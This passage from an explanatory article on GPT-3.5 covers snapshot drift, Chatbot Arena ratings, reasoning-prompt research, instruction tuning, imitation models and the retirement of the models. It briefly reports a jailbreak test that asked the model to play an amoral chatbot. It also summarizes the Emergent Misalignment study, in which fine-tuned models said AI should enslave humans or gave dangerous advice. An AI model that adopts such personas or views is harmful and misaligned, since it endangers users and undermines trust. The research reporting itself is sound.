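| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 100% | 96% |
| Code that ran exactly as the model wrote it | 22% | 2% |
| Code that ran after removal of any other text | 46% | 48% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. A jailbreak prompt tries to talk a model out of its restrictions, here by asking it to play an amoral chatbot.)

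GPT-4 often changed in the opposite direction. Its score on the prime numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, because in June it did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and only answered "No". GPT-3.5 reasoned in both months, but in March it tended to write "No" first and then conclude that the number was prime, and Chen and colleagues counted the first answer. In June, GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering.

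The drop in working code came from formatting marks that the June version put around its programs. These marks make code display nicely in a chat window but stop it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than before. The change would still have caused a serious problem for a company whose software fed the model's output straight into another program.

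In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, while regular fine-tuning changes when it displays them. They were responding to the first version of the paper, from July, in which all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score on this test fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

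Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers without small factors. They found that GPT-4 had gone from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite", and GPT-3.5 had done the reverse. None of the four snapshots was good at the task. Even when a model listed all the divisors to check, it usually gave its answer without dividing by any of them.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test, and GPT-3.5 still improved by 27 points. This doesn't rule out the critics' reading, because the new numbers were a random sample of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and 56% of those are even. Someone who called every even number composite and every odd number prime would score about 78% on such a test, slightly more than the June version did. The cleaned-up code also supports the critics' reading.

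The evidence that behavior changed is solid. On 1,506 opinion poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. As a check, Chen and colleagues also asked each version the same questions twice, and only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the closest published counterpart to its own control test, but criticizes the lack of any study of this kind that states how small a change it could detect. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT month by month, found that ChatGPT's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April.

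OpenAI responded on 20 July 2023 by adding a note to its June announcement. It wrote that most of its measurements had improved, but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It kept the March snapshots available for at least nine months longer than planned so that customers could stay with a version they had tested.

### How Chatbot Arena rates models

Fixed test questions like these do little to measure which chatbot people would rather use. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a website from the research group LMSYS that measures this preference. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which is also used in chess.

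If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the chance to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. After each vote, the winner gains K · (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a constant and P is the winner's chance under the formula. If K is 4, a favorite with a 64% chance gains 1.4 points with a win and loses 2.6 with a defeat.

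This updating gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their strength changes. A model snapshot does not change, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. Bradley–Terry uses the same formula for the chance of winning but fits all the ratings at once, choosing those that make the full set of votes most probable.

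The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. Definite ratings require setting one model to a chosen value. LMSYS's code set Meta's LLaMA-13B to 800 and later Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, to 1114. gpt-3.5-turbo was a popular point of comparison but not the formal reference.

gpt-3.5-turbo joined Chatbot Arena in early May 2023, along with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists ratings up to 19 June, with GPT-4 at 1227 points, Claude at 1178, the smaller Claude Instant at 1156 and gpt-3.5-turbo at 1130. Under the Elo formula, voters would have preferred gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 in about 36% of comparisons between the two, a respectable result for a much cheaper model.

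The models whose weights anyone could download ranked below gpt-3.5-turbo. On 19 July, according to *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side*, two versions of Vicuna held the next two places. LMSYS had made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, was apparently the first open-weight model to pass every version of gpt-3.5-turbo on Chatbot Arena. Mistral reported a rating of 1121 for it, against 1117 for the best GPT-3.5 version. A four-point lead amounts to a 51% chance of winning, so the two were effectively tied. The result still attracted attention because "GPT-3.5 level" had become shorthand for the quality of the free ChatGPT, which millions of people had used and whose abilities they roughly knew. That level also marked the boundary between commercial and open models. A developer whose model reached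 it could offer something comparable without paying OpenAI.

However, Arena votes don't measure many of the differences between models. In the December ratings, the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo had 1112 points and the March version 1106, so voters rated them almost equally. Yet the share of code that ran unaltered fell from 22% to 2% between those two versions. Formatting marks caused the drop, and a person reading an answer in a browser would barely notice them.

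A vote also doesn't establish that an answer is true, since a visitor may be asking because they don't know. Arena voters may prefer long answers that look thorough, as OpenAI had found its own trainers did. A single rating can obscure how two particular models compare. In late May 2023, Arena (the project's current name) rated Google's PaLM 2 at 1042 and Vicuna-13B at 1054. The rating formula gives PaLM 2 a 48% chance of beating Vicuna, but PaLM 2 won 53% of their direct encounters. Its rating was lower because it did worse against weak opponents.

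### Other comparisons with GPT-3.5

The first version of AlpacaEval, an automated test from Stanford researchers, uses the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 as its baseline. It gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 judge whether each answer is better than text-davinci-003's. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, so text-davinci-003 scores 50% by definition. The second version uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline instead.

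Economists and policy writers have used GPT-3.5 to measure how fast AI gets cheaper. Stanford's AI Index 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of more than 280. The starting price was that of text-davinci-003, and the first tenfold drop came within about three months, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo. The comparison rests on one exam, so a cheap model that matches GPT-3.5 on it may be better or worse at other work.

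The research organization Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, which still includes the GPT-3.5 family. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)* listed the June 2023 version at 113 points, the November version at 119 and the January 2024 version at 116, while the best model had 169. A month later, Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* listed the June version at 106, level with Meta's Llama 2-70B, and the best model at 173. The June version had not changed, but Epoch AI rescales the index from time to time.

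The differences among the three versions are small compared with the uncertainty. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* gave the November version 117 points, with a 90% interval from 106 to 122. That version beat the June one on the benchmarks but was behind it in the Arena votes of December 2023.

The June version ranked third of the 12 models on the index when it came out. By late November 2026 it ranked 213th of 247. The gap with the best model is widest on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four choices each, the January 2024 version scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model scored 96%.

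## What researchers did with the models, and how access ended

For about a year, code-davinci-002 was one of the strongest language models that people outside the big laboratories could use, and it was free. Researchers used it to develop ways of prompting a model to reason. They also compared it with the tuned models, trained other models on text-davinci-003's answers, and fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo to study how training can go wrong. This work depended on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI retired the models in stages between 2023 and 2026.

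### Getting code-davinci-002 to reason

Much of the prompting research used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The test set has 1,319 problems, most of which take several steps. When code-davinci-002 had to answer straight away, it got 19.7% right.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) raised this to 63.1% without any training. They put eight problems with step-by-step solutions before the question. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the solved problems showed only final answers, the model answered 27. When they included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

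The gain for text-davinci-002 was smaller, from 15.6% to 46.9%. OpenAI's smaller models got slightly worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. The method also did not improve results on problems that take only one step, and on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions it lowered code-davinci-002's score from 82.3% to 77.9%.

Wei and colleagues used Google's LaMDA to test some explanations for why worked steps help, since queries to GPT-3 were limited and expensive. LaMDA scored 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with worked steps. It scored 6.4% with a row of dots before the answer, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from having more tokens to compute with. It scored 6.1% when the steps came after the answer, so they don't seem to help merely by bringing up relevant knowledge. The model seems to use the steps to get to the answer.

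A single chain of steps can go wrong early and never recover. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore had the model solve each problem 40 times at temperature 0.7 and took the most common final answer. If a_i is the answer from attempt i, the method chooses

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if attempt i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning in each attempt has no effect on the vote, only the final answer.

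Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting the right answer to a problem, and its most common wrong answer comes up 15% of the time. In 40 attempts the right answer gets about 16 votes and the most common wrong answer about 6, so a model that is usually wrong on a single attempt is nearly always right after the vote. If one wrong answer came up 45% of the time instead, voting would reduce accuracy. The first situation was evidently more common on GSM8K, where voting raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.0%. Making 40 attempts takes 40 times as much computation as making one, though Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 attempts gave most of the benefit.

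Voting does not fix a model's poor arithmetic. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had code-davinci-002 write each solution as a short Python program. An ordinary Python interpreter ran the program, so the model only had to translate the problem into code. For a problem about buying five bagels at $3 each with $23, the program sets `money_initial = 23`, `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3`, then multiplies and subtracts. This method scored 72.0% on GSM8K, and 80.4% with a vote over 40 programs.

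The interpreter was essential, since the score was only 23.2% when the model had to write the program and also work out its result. Gao and colleagues also replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL still solved about 61% of these problems, while chain-of-thought prompting fell to about 20% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same as with small numbers, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the choice of what to calculate.

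| Method with code-davinci-002 | GSM8K score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| Chain of thought | 60.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Chain of thought | 63.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | Gao and colleagues |
| Chain of thought, vote over 40 | 78.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| PAL | 72.0% | Gao and colleagues |
| PAL, vote over 40 | 80.4% | Gao and colleagues |

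The three scores for plain chain of thought differ by up to 5.5 points, although they come from the same model and nominally the same method. That spread is nearly as large as PAL's advantage over chain of thought in Gao and colleagues' comparison, so comparing methods within a paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

### Did training on code teach the model to reason?

code-davinci-002 was sold for programming, but it did surprisingly well on math word problems. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in an essay tracing where GPT-3.5's abilities came from, suggested that step-by-step reasoning was a side effect of training on code. code-davinci-002 and its descendants were good at it, while the original davinci, trained on little code, was poor at it. The tuned version of davinci, text-davinci-001, was also poor at it, so instruction tuning didn't seem to be the source. Training on code is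 a plausible source, since a program breaks a task into steps that depend on earlier ones. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey from the same month, also cites work in which code-trained models reasoned better when the task was framed as writing code.

Google's models fit the pattern too. Wang and colleagues list source code among PaLM's training data, but only web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues found that, with chain-of-thought prompting, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K, about twice the score of a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

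However, Wang and colleagues also tested code-davinci-001, the previous Codex model, and it scored 14.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, so training on code was not enough by itself. code-davinci-002 may also have had newer data and much more training, and outsiders can't separate their effects from that of code. The comparison between PaLM and LaMDA has the same weakness, because the two models differ in far more than code.

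Later researchers trained models from scratch and varied the share of code, which is the right way to test the hypothesis. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, found that including code improved reasoning in ordinary language as well as programming. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that more code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, but could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or world knowledge. Both teams used models far smaller than GPT-3. Their results make it likely that code contributed to code-davinci-002's reasoning, but not that code was the main cause.

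### What instruction tuning gained and lost

code-davinci-002 also gave researchers a base model to compare with its tuned descendants. The broadest such comparison is the one by Ye and colleagues, who ran six models from davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo on nine kinds of language task, using 21 datasets. They chose three prompts per dataset and tried them with no solved examples, one example and three.

Whether tuning helped depended heavily on the examples. The table shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers, on a reading comprehension dataset (SQuAD 1.1) and a dataset for finding names of people, places and the like (ACE 2005).

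| Task | Examples | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0 | 84 | 79 | 67 | 55 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 87 | 83 | 90 | 81 |
| Finding names | 0 | 25 | 36 | 37 | 33 |
| Finding names | 3 | 67 | 36 | 54 | 48 |

On reading comprehension without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored a third lower than the base model, but much of the gap came from the scoring method. The test expected a word or phrase, while gpt-3.5-turbo tended to answer in complete sentences, which Ye and colleagues noted often contained the right answer. When given three examples of the expected format, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 26 points, and text-davinci-003 overtook the base model.

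The pattern was the opposite for finding names in text. The tuned models did better with only an instruction, but code-davinci-002 improved much more when given three examples. This is stronger evidence of a real loss, since the examples showed every model the format. Tuning also helped text-davinci-002 judge whether two sentences mean the same thing and work out what a pronoun refers to.

Some of the base model's reported lead is doubtful. Ye and colleagues wrote that it beat the other models by ten to twenty points in reading comprehension with three examples. But the exact-match scores they list for code-davinci-002 on SQuAD 1.1 are identical to its F1 scores, which looks like a copying error. On SQuAD 2.0, where the two sets of scores differ as they should, it led text-davinci-003 by nine or ten points on exact matches but only four on F1. The base model was also tested on small samples,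 which adds to the doubt. The GSM8K scores are firmer evidence that tuning reduced performance, because text-davinci-002 scored 16 points lower than its base model when both were given the same eight worked solutions.

Tuning did little to make the models more robust. Ye and colleagues also tested them on altered texts, such as laptop reviews rewritten to reverse the opinion about the feature the model was asked to judge. Without examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 fell from 93% to 59% on these and gpt-3.5-turbo from 86% to 50%.

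### Copying GPT-3.5, and retraining it

The tuned models' answers were also useful as training data. For Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), researchers started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003 and had it write more, ending up with 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. These took the place of demonstrations like those OpenAI had paid labelers to write for its own models. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on the generated examples.

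According to Futurism, the training itself cost less than $100, and the team reported that Alpaca behaved in many ways like text-davinci-003. Stanford soon took the project down, partly because the model was prone to misinformation.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether $600 could be enough to copy a leading model, which would have left OpenAI's lead worth very little. They fine-tuned open models on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters often found the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the copies had closed little of the gap in factual knowledge, programming or problem solving, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which is easy to mistake for its knowledge. Starting from a better base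 model helped much more than adding imitation data.

This means that a rater's overall impression is a poor test of whether a copy is as capable as the original. Alpaca's method still has some use, because following instructions is mostly a matter of format and style, which 52,000 examples can evidently teach.

When OpenAI opened gpt-3.5-turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, researchers could also change a GPT-3.5 model itself and test whether a small amount of bad training data would spoil its behavior more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the code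 alone can't explain the result, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

gpt-3.5-turbo showed the same effect more weakly. That makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of GPT-4o, but it reveals little about why the strength differed. Researchers could not inspect what fine-tuning through the API had changed inside either model.

### How access ended

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Codex models, including code-davinci-002, on 23 March, which left researchers too little time to finish or repeat experiments. Researchers objected, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that such policies made research on language models impossible to reproduce. OpenAI then said it would keep Codex available to academics through its Researcher Access Program. This is why OpenAI's list of retired models includes code-davinci-002 twice, with the second date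 more than nine months after the first.

| Model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, general access | 23 March 2023 |
| code-davinci-002 (second listing), text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, -0613 and -16k-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, all fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo | 23 October 2026 |

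For the January 2024 shutdown, OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for code-davinci-002. This may have suited customers with a product to maintain, but it was no help to anyone studying what instruction tuning does, because the replacement was itself tuned to follow instructions.

OpenAI later gave more notice of shutdowns. It announced the January 2024 shutdown six months ahead, and it now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires otherwise. It announced the last GPT-3.5 shutdown on 22 April 2026, six months and a day ahead.

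Fine-tuned models lasted longest. A version that a customer had made from the June 2023 snapshot could keep running for two years after OpenAI retired the snapshot. Customers had no copy of the weights, so they couldn't run these models elsewhere. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the 2026 shutdowns, one user urged the company to keep fine-tuned models in particular running, because customers had put so much work into them.

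By 18 November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any GPT-3.5 model, which is consistent with the October shutdown having gone ahead. After its shutdown date, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep access by negotiating dedicated capacity with its sales team.

### What this means for one published result

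Wang and colleagues found that voting raised code-davinci-002's GSM8K score from 60.1% to 78.0%. They tested four models and included Codex to help others check their work. Google had not released LaMDA or PaLM, but Codex was free, "so anyone can reproduce the results".

The problems and correct answers are still public, and the paper contains the exact prompts and sampling settings. A reader can check whether the worked examples contain mistakes or give away an answer, and can run the procedure on another model. The general claim that voting helps is safe, because it held for all four models and others can test it on new ones.

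Checking the 78.0% itself would require the model's solutions. Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs of 40 attempts at each of 1,319 problems, or 527,600 solutions in all. Anyone who had these solutions could extract the final answers again, recount the votes, identify the problems where voting produced a wrong answer, and check whether the reasoning behind the correct answers made sense. But in their reproducibility statement, Wang and colleagues mention only the prompts and the public access to the models, not saved solutions.

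Wei and colleagues saved more. In a checklist at the end of their paper, they say they included inputs, outputs and correct answers for LaMDA and GPT-3, and they call the GPT-3 results "fully reproducible". Their appendix mentions saved outputs only for LaMDA. Neither passage mentions code-davinci-002, which they added in the paper's fifth version.

Even a complete set of saved solutions would show only what the model did at the time. It couldn't explain why three teams got 60.1%, 63.1% and 65.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, a gap of about 73 problems between the lowest and highest. The teams may have extracted answers differently or used slightly different prompts, or the model behind the name may have changed. Running all three setups side by side would have narrowed this down in an afternoon. Researchers also can no longer give code-davinci-002 new problems to see how much of its score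 came from training on similar ones.

UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, is the only one of the four models in Wang and colleagues' paper that anyone can still download and rerun unchanged. Voting raised its GSM8K score from 4.1% to 7.3%.

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to train models there on 6 January 2027. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down on 14 January. After that, researchers won't be able to repeat either side of Betley and colleagues' comparison between gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through the standard API, though they can still run the experiment on open models.
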